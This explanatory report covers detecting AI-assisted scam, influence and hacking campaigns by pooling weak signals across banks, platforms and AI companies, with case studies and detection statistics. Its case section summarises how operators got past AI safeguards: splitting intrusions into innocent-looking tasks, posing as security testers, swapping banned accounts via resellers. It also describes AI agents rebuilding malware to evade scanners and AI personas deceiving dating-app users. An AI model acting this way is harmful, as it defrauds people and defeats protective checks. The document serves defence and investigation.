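# Detecting AI-assisted fraud, influence and attack campaigns by pooling weak signals from many victims

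## Why can no single victim see an AI-assisted campaign?

A campaign is a set of fraudulent, manipulative or hostile acts that one operator or group carries out against many targets. Scam rings, covert propaganda networks and hacking groups all run campaigns, and many now use generative AI, software that writes text or imitates voices and faces on request. Operators used to send the same email to a million inboxes, so a filter that had caught it once could catch it again. With AI, an operator can address every target differently at almost no extra cost, and the evidence each target holds looks like an isolated incident or like nothing at all. One proposed remedy is to combine the faint evidence that many victims and institutions hold and look for a pattern across it. Public health agencies have long watched for disease outbreaks in a similar way.

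### An invented campaign

Suppose in January a crew of three buys a leaked list of 6,000 customers' names, addresses and phone numbers from a regional heating-oil supplier. They use a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, to write each customer a different message. Some get a curt overdue notice, some a friendly note about a billing error, and some a warning that their next delivery is on hold. For 300 older customers, the crew uses voice cloning, which imitates a person's voice from a recording, to sound like the driver who has filled their tanks for years. Anyone who replies reaches a chat agent that patiently answers every question.

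Over three weeks, 400 people with accounts at eight banks pay an average of $480 each. Their money goes to 40 mule accounts (accounts that criminals use to receive and pass on stolen money) at five other banks. Each mule account receives ten payments, and its holder moves the money on within a day or two.

The crew and its customers are made up, but the sums are ordinary. In Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026), a survey of 5,173 US adults, the median loss to a scam was $500.

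### Who holds which piece

| Who | What they hold | What they lack | The innocent reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim | One message or call, one payment | The other 399 payments | A muddle over a bill |
| Sending bank | Payments by up to 100 customers to new payees | The messages, and where the money went next | Household bills in winter |
| Receiving bank | Eight accounts with ten incoming payments each | The reason the strangers paid | People selling things online |
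| Phone company or social platform | Numbers and profiles that contact many strangers | Any knowledge of payments | A firm chasing invoices |
| AI company | Requests for payment reminders in many styles | The recipients, and whether they paid | A bookkeeper at work |
| Police | A complaint or two in each town | Bank and platform records, and the next town's complaints | Unrelated petty frauds |

The receiving banks come closest to having enough evidence to act, because they can see ten strangers pay into one account and the holder soon empty it. But people who sell furniture online or collect money for a class trip produce much the same record, so a bank that froze every such account would mostly freeze those of innocent customers.

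The sending banks hear from some victims, but only after they have paid. Victims in Gallup's survey reported 55% of scams to a bank or other financial institution. At that rate, 220 of the 400 victims would complain, fewer than 30 to each bank on average, and they would describe different pretexts and name different payees. The problem is worse when victims pay quickly. In some cases where criminals impersonate a company's executives, the victim sends the money within 10 to 30 minutes of first contact (Jagtiani, Rau and colleagues, 2026, *AI-Enabled Fraud Is On the Rise*).

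Victims in Gallup's survey reported 18% of scams to state or local police. At that rate, a three-week campaign with 400 victims would lead to 72 police complaints, spread over dozens of towns. Federal agencies would receive fewer. Victims reported 11% of scams that cost between $125 and $1,999 to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, or to federal law enforcement, which would mean 44 of the 400. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), or about 58,000 every three weeks. Even if all 44 victims complained to IC3, their complaints would be scattered among those 58,000.

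An AI company may have the text of every message the crew sent and still see no evidence of a crime, because a fraudulent reminder about an unpaid bill can read just like a real one. It may also have only some of the messages. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) describes operators who combine AI with ordinary websites and social media accounts, and who may use different AI models at different stages of the work. If the crew runs an open-weight model, one whose files anyone can copy, on its own computers, no AI company sees any of the messages. Outside leads are therefore important. OpenAI began investigating one Cambodia-based scam operation after a tip from WhatsApp, according to its report *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026).

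In its July report on fraud, the US House Financial Services Committee (2026) describes a division of knowledge like the one in the table. According to the committee, banks can see fraudulent transactions but not the texts, advertisements and social media messages that led to them. Telecommunications companies see scam calls but not where the money went. Platforms see fake profiles but not the accounts that scammers use them to drain, and police lack the real-time data that private firms hold.

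The same splitting happens within a single industry and within government. Compliance Alliance's *Heard it Through the FI Portal*, a commentary for bank compliance staff, points out that one institution sees an account opened, another a login, a third the transfer and a fourth the withdrawal. At least 13 US federal agencies work against scams, each largely on its own, according to GAO's *Government-wide Strategy Expeditiously Needed to Counter Scams* (2026), testimony by the US Congress's audit office.

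More data would not help by itself. The committee counts more than 28 million reports that financial institutions filed in fiscal year 2025 under the Bank Secrecy Act, the main US anti-money-laundering law, but says the Treasury and the police do too little to connect them. Companies also don't always act on the evidence they have. The Wall Street Journal, cited by the Consumer Federation of America (2026), reported that Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, lets suspicious advertisers collect up to 32 automated fraud strikes before it bans them. Other firms hold back for legal reasons. One telecommunications company told committee staff about past cases in which the regulator fined companies for sharing information with each other.

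### The terms, in numbers

The heating-oil fraud is one campaign with three perpetrators and 400 paying victims. A **weak signal** is a report or observation that is somewhat more likely if a campaign exists but doesn't prove it alone. Suppose 90% of the payments the crew obtains go to a payee the customer has never paid before, compared with 30% of ordinary payments. A first-time payee is then three times as common in the fraud, but almost all payments to first-time payees are still legitimate.

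A **linking feature** is anything that ties two reports to one operator, such as a payee account, a web domain, a device or a script. In the example, one mule account links ten victims, and one phone that logs into five such accounts links fifty. In June 2026 the US Treasury's financial crime unit, FinCEN, listed overlapping devices and internet addresses among the indicators of suspected fraud that banks may share with one another. Compliance Alliance, which summarizes that guidance, warns that a device match still needs context, since family members share phones.

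**Pooling** means combining signals from different victims or institutions before anyone judges them. Ten people who paid into one mule account might use seven different banks, so that no bank sees more than two of the payments. Someone with the pooled records would see all ten and could compare them with the victims' complaints.

The remaining terms describe how well a detector works. A detector is any rule or program that picks out suspicious cases. Suppose the largest sending bank examines 100,000 payments during the three weeks, and 100 of them belong to the campaign.

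- The **base rate** is the share of all examined cases that really belong to a campaign: 100 in 100,000, or 0.1%.
- **Sensitivity**, also called recall, is the share of real cases that the detector flags. If it flags 80 of the 100, sensitivity is 80%.
- The **false alarm rate** is the share of innocent cases that it flags. If it flags 720 of the 99,900 innocent payments, the rate is about 0.7%.
- **Precision** is the share of alerts that are right. The detector has raised 800 alerts and 80 are right, so precision is 10%.

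Some reports use "false positive rate" for the share of alerts that are wrong, which is 90% here, and others use it for the 0.7%, so the same detector can look useless or excellent depending on which number a vendor reports. A detector whose alerts are right only 10% of the time is plausible, at least as an illustration. Jagtiani and colleagues imagine a regional bank that handles 800 alerts a day and closes roughly 90% of them as false positives.

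Sensitivity can also apply to whole campaigns, and the false alarm rate to stretches of time. A system that catches three campaigns out of four has a sensitivity of 75%, and one that raises an alarm in two of 50 campaign-free weeks has a false alarm rate of 4%.

### How much fraud goes unreported

Consumers filed 3 million fraud reports for 2025 in the FTC's shared database and reported losing $15.9 billion, up from just over $12 billion the year before, according to the FTC's testimony to Congress, *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026). Losses in complaints to the FBI for the same year totaled $20.9 billion, 26% more than in 2024, including $17.7 billion from fraud carried out by internet or other technology. The two totals shouldn't be added, because the FBI passes complaints on to the FTC's database. According to the GAO, there is no government-wide estimate of the number of scams or the money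 lost.

Surveys suggest that consumers lose much more to scams than they report. Gallup, working with the nonprofit Stop Scams Alliance, estimates that US adults lost $68 billion to scams in 2025. It found that 5.8% of respondents had lost money themselves, with an average loss of $4,371, and applied those figures to about 267 million adults. The average depends on a few hundred victims and a handful of very large losses, so the 95% confidence interval runs from $33 billion to $114 billion. Even the bottom of that range is twice what consumers reported to the FTC. The FTC's own upper estimate, for 2024, is $195.9 billion, so the total remains very uncertain.

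For anyone who wants to pool reports, the most useful finding is that victims told somebody about 79% of scams but reported only 13% to the FTC or federal law enforcement. Pape (2026), in *Banks See $68 Billion In Scam Losses Washington Misses*, brought this to the banking industry's attention in July and observed that banks pass on almost nothing they learn from their customers. Banks and Meta helped pay for the survey, and the finding is convenient for some of these sponsors because it bears on a dispute over whether banks should get legal protection for sharing data. However, a separate poll, AP-NORC's *Fifty-eight percent of adults report receiving scam attempts daily*, supports it, finding that 58% of people who had been scammed told their bank or card company, 45% told the online platform and 15% told federal law enforcement.

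Reports to the government are also skewed toward larger losses. Gallup found that victims reported 20% of scams of $2,000 or more to federal authorities, and 3% of scams under $125. An operator who takes a little from many people is therefore least likely to show up in federal files. Covert influence campaigns are even harder to count this way, because the people they reach have no loss to report and mostly don't know that anything happened.

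### How many cases involve AI?

Nobody knows how much fraud is AI-assisted. The FBI labelled 22,364 of its 2025 complaints (2.2%) "AI Related", with losses of $893 million (4.3% of the total). The label means only that the complaint mentions artificial intelligence, so a complaint about a fake "AI trading" platform could get it even if the swindlers used no AI. The label also misses victims who don't know AI was involved, such as someone who spent three months confiding in a chatbot they believed was a woman.

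The breakdown by type of crime suggests that the second error is the bigger one. About 6% of investment fraud complaints carry the AI label, compared with about half a percent (135 of 24,768) of complaints about business email compromise, in which criminals pose as a colleague or supplier to redirect a payment. Language models are well suited to writing convincing business emails, so the low share is probably because a fluent email gives its reader no reason to think of AI, whereas a video of a celebrity promoting a cryptocurrency sometimes does. The FBI says that many victims of investment scams do not realize how far AI may be involved.

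Gallup asked scam victims directly, and 12% said the scam included AI or a deepfake, a synthetic imitation of a real person. That is more than five times the FBI's share, though the two figures measure different things. Gallup also warns that victims may be unable to tell when AI was used. As the tools improve, victims will notice AI less often, so either figure could fall while the use of AI rises. The FBI began using the label too recently for its report to show a trend.

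The missing count may matter less for detection than it seems to. To stop the heating-oil crew, a bank needs to know that one crew sent the messages, whether or not a machine wrote them. AI can make that harder to tell because, according to the FBI, it lets scammers quickly produce thousands of conversations that look different to each victim, so even two victims who compared notes might not realize that the same crew had contacted them.

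### Correlation in place of a conclusive case

Investigators like to start from one conclusive case, such as one with a seized server, a confession, or a victim whose evidence leads to the operator. The heating-oil campaign has no such case. Investigators have only correlation, meaning reports that resemble or overlap one another more than they would by chance. The question is whether that correlation can replace a conclusive case.

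Innocent people also act alike, which is called benign coordination. For example, a cold snap could lead several hundred households to pay forty small oil dealers and boiler repairers they had never paid before. In the sending banks' records, those payments would look much like payments to the fraud crew.

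## What links the victims of a campaign when AI varies every message?

To tell the heating-oil crew's victims from households that paid honest dealers, an investigator needs something that only the victims share. In email fraud, that used to be the message.

### The loss of duplicate text

Email providers could catch bulk messages without understanding them. A program gave each incoming message a fingerprint, a short code computed from its characters, and counted how many mailboxes received the same code. If 50,000 identical messages arrived within an hour and a few recipients complained, the provider could block the rest. Spammers responded by adding random words, and providers switched to fuzzy fingerprints, which change only a little when the text changes a little. Both methods pool signals from many mailboxes and use the text to link them.

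Many criminals still rely on small changes to their messages. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Modern Phishing Email Content* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 2.9 million phishing emails that members of the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry coalition, reported between June 2025 and June 2026. Some extortion emails had subject lines that differed only in punctuation. Another email had a button that read "Download SSA Document", with digits hidden between the letters so that a filter reading the underlying code would not find the phrase. A filter can beat both tricks if it compares only what the recipient sees and tolerates small differences.

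Matching messages by their wording doesn't work when a language model has rewritten each one from scratch. The heating-oil crew's curt overdue notice and its friendly note about a billing error have the same purpose but hardly any words in common. Translation removes the remaining overlap between messages to victims who speak different languages. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) describes accounts, apparently connected to an operation in Cambodia, that used its models to translate and write comments for a romance scam on X, Facebook, Instagram and LINE.

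Identities and software are now as easy to vary as messages. FinCEN (2024) reports that criminals have combined AI-generated photos with stolen or invented personal details to create fake identities. Ten applications for a bank account can therefore come with ten different faces. App stores look for copycat apps by comparing their code. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a studio in China that ran more than 20 dating apps and gave the internal components different names in each one to defeat that comparison.

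### Can AI-written messages still be grouped?

A direct test would mix AI-written messages from several known operators and measure how accurately a program could sort them by operator. Researchers don't seem to have published one for scams or phishing, so the evidence is indirect.

Park and colleagues started with 3.8 million reported emails. Removing exact copies and incomplete messages left 2.9 million, so at most 24% of the reports were surplus copies. Exact matching would therefore connect only a minority of the reports. But the researchers didn't measure how many of the emails AI had written, and they didn't group near-copies into campaigns. Nobody knows how many operators sent the 2.9 million emails.

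*A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* (2026) reports that phishing emails generated for the study with commercial language models resembled legitimate mail more closely than older phishing did. The experiment tested whether phishing can be told apart from legitimate mail, not whether it can be sorted by operator, and real criminals may prompt their models differently. Still, the result also counts against grouping by text. If the crew's messages are scattered among genuine payment reminders, any group broad enough to include them all will include many honest businesses too.

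One way around this is to use text only as a second step. *EPhishCADE* (2025), a method for sorting phishing emails into campaigns, first builds graphs of how the web addresses in the emails connect. It then merges the text of each connected group into one document and combines groups whose documents use similar vocabulary. The vocabulary measure gives most weight to words that are frequent in one document and rare in the others, and a paraphrasing model could replace those words. Paraphrasing would leave the web addresses unchanged, but the operator could buy new ones.

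The structure of a scam varies less than its wording. Of the 143,089 PDF attachments that Park and colleagues examined, more than 92,000 (65%) combined a fake invoice, the name of a real company and a request to get in touch outside email, usually by phone. The researchers suggest that filters should look for such combinations, which makes sense for spotting phishing. But this combination does little to identify the operator, because so many attachments share it, and those that asked for a call or message contained 44,344 different phone numbers.

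### Features that cost something to change

The heating-oil crew can rewrite 6,000 messages for a few dollars. Replacing its 40 mule accounts would be much harder, because each new account needs a willing person or a false identity good enough to pass a bank's checks. The most useful features for linking victims are those an operator must spend money or effort to vary.

| Linking feature | Who can see it | How easily an operator can change it |
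|---|---|---|
| Mule account | The victim, the sending bank and the receiving bank | Slowly, by recruiting, buying or faking another account holder |
| Crypto wallet | The victim, and on most blockchains anyone who looks | A new address is free, but hiding where the money goes next is harder |
| Domain and hosting | Recipients, email providers, registrars and hosting companies | Cheaply, and AI agents can do the work |
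| Phone number | Recipients and phone companies | Cheaply |
| Device | Banks, platforms and apps that it logs in to | With some effort, by replacing it or using software that imitates another |
| Timing | Anyone with dated records | At no direct cost, but a slower campaign earns money more slowly |
| Order of steps in a script | The victim, the messaging platform and sometimes the AI company | The wording is easy to change, but the route to a payment is less so |
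| Accounts at an AI company | That company | Cheaply, through resellers and false sign-ups |

A shared wallet address can link emails whose wording differs, but operators can quickly remove that link by changing addresses. Park and colleagues found 2,539 wallet addresses in emails that demanded cryptocurrency. Only 438 appeared in more than one email, but they made up 75% of all appearances. One address appeared in 465 emails, none of them exact copies of another. An exact-match filter would have treated these as 465 separate messages, but searching pooled reports for the address would have found them all. Some operators already avoided reusing addresses. Emails demanding Litecoin contained 917 addresses of one type in 1,070 appearances, so nearly every email had its own.

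An operator who uses a new cryptocurrency address for each victim must still collect the money somewhere. Burns Koven (2026), of Chainalysis, which sells blockchain analysis, told a US Senate committee that such analysis can trace illicit proceeds and produce leads on who is behind a scam. It works less well on some currencies. Monero conceals what each recipient holds, so Park and colleagues excluded its addresses.

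Phone numbers matter more than they used to. In an older archive of phishing emails, the share of fake invoices that asked the recipient to make contact by phone or messaging app rose from 6.7% in 2015 to 46.9% in 2025. But the numbers varied widely, and the ten most common appeared in only 10.7% of the PDFs that contained one. In 79% of emails with a PDF, the request to call, click or reply was in the attachment, not the message text, so an email provider that scanned only the text would have had no number to compare.

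Domains used to take some time to register and set up, but Anthropic described a Russian espionage group whose AI agents researched and registered domains, then configured the servers for sending phishing emails. Shared infrastructure can still reveal an operator. Anthropic used it to connect a second group of accounts to a contractor in China that was monitoring dissidents. The link is weaker when many innocent people use the same infrastructure. In two other Chinese cases, Anthropic found the same exit point of a commercial VPN, a service that hides users' locations by routing their traffic through shared addresses, but thousands of strangers may use that exit point.

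Device data helps link victims mainly through the mule accounts that receive their money. When a scammer persuades a real customer to pay, the customer logs in from the usual place with the right password and passes every standard check, as Butler (2026) reported in *AI-powered fraud* from interviews with two companies that sell fraud-detection products. The scammers' phone appears only when someone uses it to open or empty the mule accounts.

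Timing and the order of steps are harder to use. AI agents can work faster than any human team, but an operator can slow them down, and innocent customers also act in bursts when a bill is due. As for the order of steps, Anthropic investigated several groups of data thieves who used their own tools and seemed largely unrelated. Its analysts had detailed records of the intrusions, and they judged from the groups' similar methods and aims that all were part of one operation, probably affiliated with the extortion collective ShinyHunters. A bank that knows only that a customer received a message, made a call and sent a payment has far less to compare.

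AI accounts are the easiest of these features for an operator to replace in bulk. After Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that it attributes to an Alibaba campaign to copy Anthropic's models, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool of accounts.

A shared feature may also lead to a supplier rather than a single operator. In September 2026 FinCEN warned that overseas scam centers buy account creation, phishing and money laundering from online marketplaces. Two victims who paid into the same mule account may have been defrauded by unconnected crews that hired the same launderer. Separate groups can share a source of AI access too. Anthropic traced one set of accounts to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, and in an earlier case it found a Telegram bot that wrote dating messages for other scammers. Closing down a supplier may stop more fraud than catching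 one crew, but an analyst who treats everyone connected to the supplier as one campaign will overestimate the campaign's size and could accuse the wrong people.

### How investigators found six cases

In published cases, investigators could have used these features to discover a campaign by joining weak signals, or to find the rest of a campaign from one strong lead.

*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes the best-documented case of AI-run hacking. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a group, which it considers Chinese and state-sponsored, using Claude against about 30 technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group broke into a handful of them. Claude did 80% to 90% of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

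The operators told Claude that they worked for cybersecurity firms and were testing defenses. Their software split each attack into small jobs that looked legitimate on their own, such as scanning a network or checking whether a password worked. According to Anthropic, "the sustained nature of the attack triggered detection." Investigators then spent ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts as they found them and notifying the targets. The first alarm seems to have come from many requests that each proved little. That is close to pooling weak signals, but all of them were in one company's records. Anthropic doesn't say whether the alarm involved one account or several.

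OpenAI's investigation of a Cambodian scam network began with a strong outside lead, the tip from WhatsApp. The accounts very likely belonged to people in or around the border city of Poipet. OpenAI says scammers often move between types of scam or combine several in one operation, so a search for fake investment advice, for example, could have missed much of what such a network did. Starting from known accounts avoids that problem because investigators can look at everything those accounts did.

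Another strong lead came from a ChatGPT user who described covert tactics against critics of the Chinese government, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026). OpenAI searched public sources and found online activity that matched some of those tactics. This was an influence campaign, but using one user's disclosures to guide a wider search would also suit fraud investigations.

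The Chinese dating apps were a much larger campaign. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 AI personas talking with at least 25,000 people, who had signed up for apps that promised human matches. The studio also paid real people to make video calls when a user became suspicious. The instructions to Claude resembled those of an ordinary role-play or companion app, and no single conversation showed the deception or the charges.

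Anthropic doesn't say how it first noticed the studio. It says that most of the accounts belonged to proxy networks, which resell access to AI models, and that its general checks for account abuse often catch such accounts. If that happened here, the first clue was how the studio got access to Claude, and Anthropic discovered the romance scam afterward.

The published account of the Russian espionage group that automated its domains also omits the first lead. The group planned or carried out attacks on more than 20 organizations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Its AI agents checked whether security products had recognized its malware and, if so, rebuilt it until the products no longer recognized it. Sharing a fingerprint of the old version with other targets would have helped them only until the next rebuild.

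The sixth case comes from AU10TIX, which verifies customers' identities for other businesses. In 2025 it described fraudsters it calls "repeaters", who submit slightly different versions of a synthetic identity, with a changed facial feature or background, to find out which versions a platform accepts. They then use the successful ones against banks, cryptocurrency platforms and other businesses. Each application looks like an isolated event to the business that receives it, but a verification company with many clients can compare them. This is the clearest example of pooling among the six, but it has the thinnest evidence, because AU10TIX sells identity checks and describes a technique rather than an identified crew.

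Of the six cases, two began with one strong lead, one began with a build-up of activity inside a single company, one depended on comparing records from different businesses, and two have no published explanation. Five of the six involve a specific operator, and none of the published accounts of those five shows investigators discovering the campaign by pooling weak reports from several institutions.

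That isn't strong evidence that pooling fails. The companies chose which cases to publish, and Anthropic says its own are notable examples, not typical misuse. The companies may also keep detection methods secret so that criminals can't avoid them. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists detection tools, its enforcement team, intelligence partners and public sources as sources of leads, but not how often each one produces a case. If nobody pooled the evidence, campaigns that only pooling could have exposed are also likely to be missing from the record.

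The cases show that linking features are useful once an investigator has a starting point. A bank that knows of one mule account can check who else paid into it. Without a known mule account, the bank has to search every account for suspicious overlaps, and many of the overlaps it finds will be innocent.

### FinCEN's deepfake tag

The US government can already pool signs of AI-assisted fraud across banks through suspicious activity reports, which banks must file when they suspect certain crimes. On November 13, 2024, FinCEN issued an alert about deepfakes, after banks had been describing them more often in these reports since 2023. Criminals were using AI to alter or create identity documents, opening accounts with them, and using those as mule accounts to receive and launder money from other frauds.

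Banks often found the fakes by rechecking the documents a customer had used to open an account. For example, an image search might show that the photo came from an online gallery of AI-generated faces. In other cases, the account first looked suspicious for another reason, such as a login from an unexpected place, money that left as soon as it arrived, or apparent coordination among similar accounts. FinCEN cautioned that none of its warning signs is proof on its own.

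The alert asked banks to write "FIN-2024-DEEPFAKEFRAUD" in both a report's field for notes to FinCEN and its narrative, where the bank explains its suspicions. One search for the tag should bring up every report in which a bank suspected a deepfake and followed the instructions, so an analyst doesn't have to guess whether the bank wrote "deepfake", "altered license" or "AI-generated photo".

However, the tag shows what method was used but doesn't identify the operator, so an analyst still needs a shared account, address or photo to connect two tagged reports. The tag also depends on what the bank notices. FinCEN's definition of a deepfake includes text, but banks rarely see the messages that led a customer to pay. The heating-oil crew's cloned voices would produce a tagged report only if a victim described the call and someone at the bank suspected cloning.

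FinCEN doesn't appear to have published any analysis based on the tag. As of June 2026, its list of such studies, *Financial Trend Analyses*, included reports on ransomware, fentanyl and Iranian shadow banking but none on deepfakes. The agency still considers the alert current. Its 2026 notice on relationship scams, *Dating or Defrauding*, directed banks to the alert for filing instructions and key terms.

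Another FinCEN alert shows what a tag might eventually make possible. In September 2023 the agency warned banks about fake cryptocurrency investments, often pitched by a supposed friend or romantic partner, and gave them a key term for reporting these scams. In September 2026 it published an analysis of 33,904 reports describing about $12.7 billion in suspected activity. The analysis covers reports filed from September 8, 2023, the day of the alert, so the key term probably helped FinCEN find them. The agency's announcement of the analysis doesn't mention the deepfake tag.

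That analysis took three years. FinCEN was faster on two other subjects. It published a study of check fraud involving stolen mail 18 months after its alert, and one of financial exploitation of older people 22 months after its advisory. The deepfake tag dates from November 2024, so an analysis may still come. Banks can learn from a published analysis which methods criminals use, but even at the faster pace it comes far too late to stop a campaign that lasts three weeks.

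## How much can many weak reports prove together?

In the best case, eleven reports that each prove almost nothing can together make it more likely than not that a campaign exists. This requires that the reports be independent and that the investigator know which ones to group, but fraud reports seldom meet either condition.

### Multiplying weak evidence

The calculation starts from the likelihood ratio: the probability of an observation if there is a campaign, divided by its probability if there isn't. In the heating-oil example, a first-time payment to a payee is three times as common in the fraud as among ordinary payments, so its likelihood ratio is 3. Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities, each independent report multiplies the odds by its ratio:

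odds after n reports = starting odds × 3ⁿ

Suppose the odds that a bank account belongs to a fraud crew are 1 to 100,000, and each new stranger who pays into it triples those odds. Ten strangers multiply the odds by 59,049, raising them to about 0.6 to 1. An eleventh raises them to almost 1.8 to 1, a probability of 64%. After fourteen, the probability is 98%.

A crew ten times rarer would take only two more reports to expose. The strength of each report matters much more than the crew's rarity. With a likelihood ratio of 10, five reports reach even odds. With a ratio of 1.5 it takes 29, and with 1.1 it takes 121. An operator who uses AI to make every approach look more ordinary pushes the ratio toward 1. The heating-oil crew's mule accounts receive only ten payments each, too few to reach even odds at a ratio of 1.5 or 1.1.

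Reports can also be evidence against a campaign. Only 10% of the crew's payments go to a familiar payee, compared with 70% of ordinary ones, so such a payment has a likelihood ratio of one seventh and cancels the evidence from nearly two first-time payments. A bank that counts only the suspicious payments will overestimate the evidence for a campaign.

### Adding up signals and p-values

Many signals are measurements, such as how unusual a payment's size or timing is. An analyst can put them on one scale by counting how many standard deviations each lies above normal. If n independent signals average δ standard deviations above normal, their sum grows in proportion to n, but its random variation grows only in proportion to √n. The sum therefore lies δ√n standard deviations above normal, and doubling that distance takes four times as many reports. If δ = 0.2, a single report is indistinguishable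 from noise, but the sum of 100 reports lies 2 standard deviations above normal and the sum of 400 lies 4 above.

Banks that don't want to share individual reports could share p-values instead. A p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a result at least as extreme as the one observed. Fisher's method adds up −2 ln p across the k banks and compares the total with a chi-squared distribution with 2k degrees of freedom, the distribution it would follow by chance. Stouffer's method converts each p-value back into standard deviations, adds them and divides by √k. A third method looks only at the smallest p-value and corrects for the number of banks. The three can disagree widely about the same eight banks:

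| Evidence at the eight banks | Fisher | Stouffer | Smallest p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each has p = 0.10 | 0.002 | 0.0001 | 0.57 |
| One has p = 0.0001, seven have p = 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.0008 |

Stouffer's method works best when every bank holds a little evidence, and taking the smallest p-value works best when one bank holds nearly all of it. *Choosing Between Methods of Combining p-values* (2017) shows that each of the common methods is the most powerful test possible in some setting, so choosing one means guessing how the campaign has spread its victims. Fisher's method is a compromise, but according to *On p-value combination of independent and frequent signals* (2022) it can have little power when only some of the p-values carry a signal. In public health, *Combining digital data streams and epidemic networks for real time outbreak detection* (2025) uses Stouffer's method to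 combine the signals within each region, giving every data stream equal weight.

### What a correlation of 0.01 costs

All of these methods, in their basic form, assume independence. Suppose instead that every pair of reports has a correlation of ρ, perhaps because a news story prompts many people to complain in the same week. The variance of the average of n reports, measured in units of one report's variance, is then

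(1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

because the sum contains n variances and n(n − 1) covariances. With ρ = 0.01, 1,000 reports are worth about 91 independent ones. Ten thousand are worth 99, and no number of reports is worth more than 100.

A correlation as small as 0.01 is hard to notice, since distinguishing it from zero takes roughly 40,000 paired observations. An analyst who overlooks it will underestimate the standard deviation of the sum of 1,000 reports by a factor of 3.3. An alarm set at three of the assumed standard deviations, which should go off by chance in one week out of 740, will instead do so in nearly one week out of five.

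The calculation for the mule account has the same flaw. Someone who opens an account to sell furniture is paid almost entirely by strangers, so ten first-time payments into that account reflect one fact about its owner. If 2% of innocent accounts are like this, an innocent account has at least a 2% chance of showing ten first-time payments in a row, compared with 35% for a mule account. The likelihood ratio for all ten payments is then at most about 17, not 59,049, and the odds of fraud are still only about 1 to 5,700.

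### When nobody knows which reports belong together

Suppose the eight sending banks pool 500,000 payments from the three weeks, including all 400 that the crew obtained. About 150,000 would go to first-time payees even without the campaign, and that number varies by chance with a standard deviation of 324. The campaign adds 240, which raises the total by only 0.7 standard deviations. Pooling hasn't helped much because it also brought in so many legitimate payments.

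Statisticians model this problem as a sparse mixture. Each report has a score, measured in standard deviations above the usual level. If there is no campaign, all n scores follow the standard normal distribution. If there is one, a small unknown fraction ε of the scores come from a normal distribution with a higher average, μ, and we don't know which scores those are. The mathematician Yuri Ingster worked out in the 1990s when a test can tell the two situations apart, and Donoho and Jin (2004) supplied a practical test in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*. One use they had in mind was detecting a bioweapon early, when a few places have slightly more illness than usual but none stands out.

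The name comes from the statistician John Tukey, who told students about a young psychologist delighted to find that 11 of 250 tests were significant at the 5% level. Chance alone would have produced about 12.5. Tukey suggested testing whether the number of significant results was itself surprising. Donoho and Jin do this at every significance level α up to a limit and keep the largest result:

higher criticism = the maximum over α of √n × (share of p-values below α − α) / √(α(1 − α))

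They tried it on synthetic data, with a million scores of which 1,000 came from a distribution 2.04 standard deviations above normal. The normal distribution gives the expected results at several cutoffs:

| Cutoff, in standard deviations | Innocent reports above it | Campaign reports above it | Precision | Excess over chance, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 22,700 | 515 | 2% | 3.3 |
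| 3 | 1,350 | 168 | 11% | 4.5 |
| 4 | 32 | 25 | 44% | 4.4 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 84% | Too few to score |

*Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (Donoho and Jin, 2015) reports simulations in which chance alone pushed the highest excess above about 3.3 in only one run in 20. An excess of 4.5 is therefore good evidence of a campaign. But eight out of nine reports flagged at the cutoff that gives this excess are innocent.

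### The detection boundary

How rare and how faint can a campaign be before no test can find it? To answer this, Donoho and Jin write the campaign's share of the reports as ε = n^(−β), where a larger β means a rarer campaign. In a million reports, β = 1/2 corresponds to 1,000 campaign reports, 2/3 to 100 and 5/6 to 10. They write the strength of each signal as μ = √(2r ln n), so a larger r means a stronger signal. As n grows, detection is possible if r is greater than

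- β − 1/2, when β is between 1/2 and 3/4
- (1 − √(1 − β))², when β is between 3/4 and 1

and impossible if r is smaller. Below this boundary, the best test does no better than guessing. Above it, both missed campaigns and false alarms become vanishingly rare, and higher criticism achieves this without knowing β or r. Fisher's method fails throughout this range of β, as long as no single signal is strong enough to stand out from the noise. Looking only for the strongest report works for the rarest campaigns but misses some that higher criticism would catch when β is below 3/4. The same is true of methods that control the false discovery rate, which draw up a list of suspects and limit the expected share of wrong names on it.

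Identifying which reports belong to a campaign takes a much stronger signal than detecting that the campaign exists. *Rare and Weak effects in Large-Scale Inference* (Jin and Ke, 2014) shows that an analyst can pick out most of the campaign's reports only if r is greater than β, and all of them only if r is greater than (1 + √(1 − β))². For 100 campaign reports in a million, the formulas give a minimum signal of 2.1 standard deviations for detecting the campaign, 4.3 for identifying most of its reports and 8.3 for identifying all of them. If the signal is between 2.1 and 4.3, an investigator can prove that some campaign exists but can't say which reports belong to it. Even the best method of sorting the reports would make about as many mistakes as calling every one innocent.

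The formulas describe what happens as n grows without limit, and they are too optimistic for realistic numbers of reports. With 100 campaign reports at 2.1 standard deviations, only about three would score above 4, too few to notice among the 32 innocent reports that also would. Donoho and Jin's 2004 paper includes a case that is detectable in theory, but even with ten billion observations the average excess is smaller than what chance typically produces.

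### What an investigator can do with an unidentified campaign

An investigator who knows only that a campaign exists can justify measures that burden each innocent person only slightly. A bank might warn its customers about fake fuel bills or hold first-time payments for a day. It couldn't justify freezing the accounts behind the 1,500 or so reports that score above 3 in the synthetic example, because almost 90% of those accounts are innocent.

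But it could use that list to decide where to gather more evidence. If an analyst had four independent facts about each report, each as informative as the original score, the signal would double to 4.1 standard deviations under the square-root law. A cutoff of 4 would then catch about 530 of the 1,000 campaign reports and still only 32 innocent ones.

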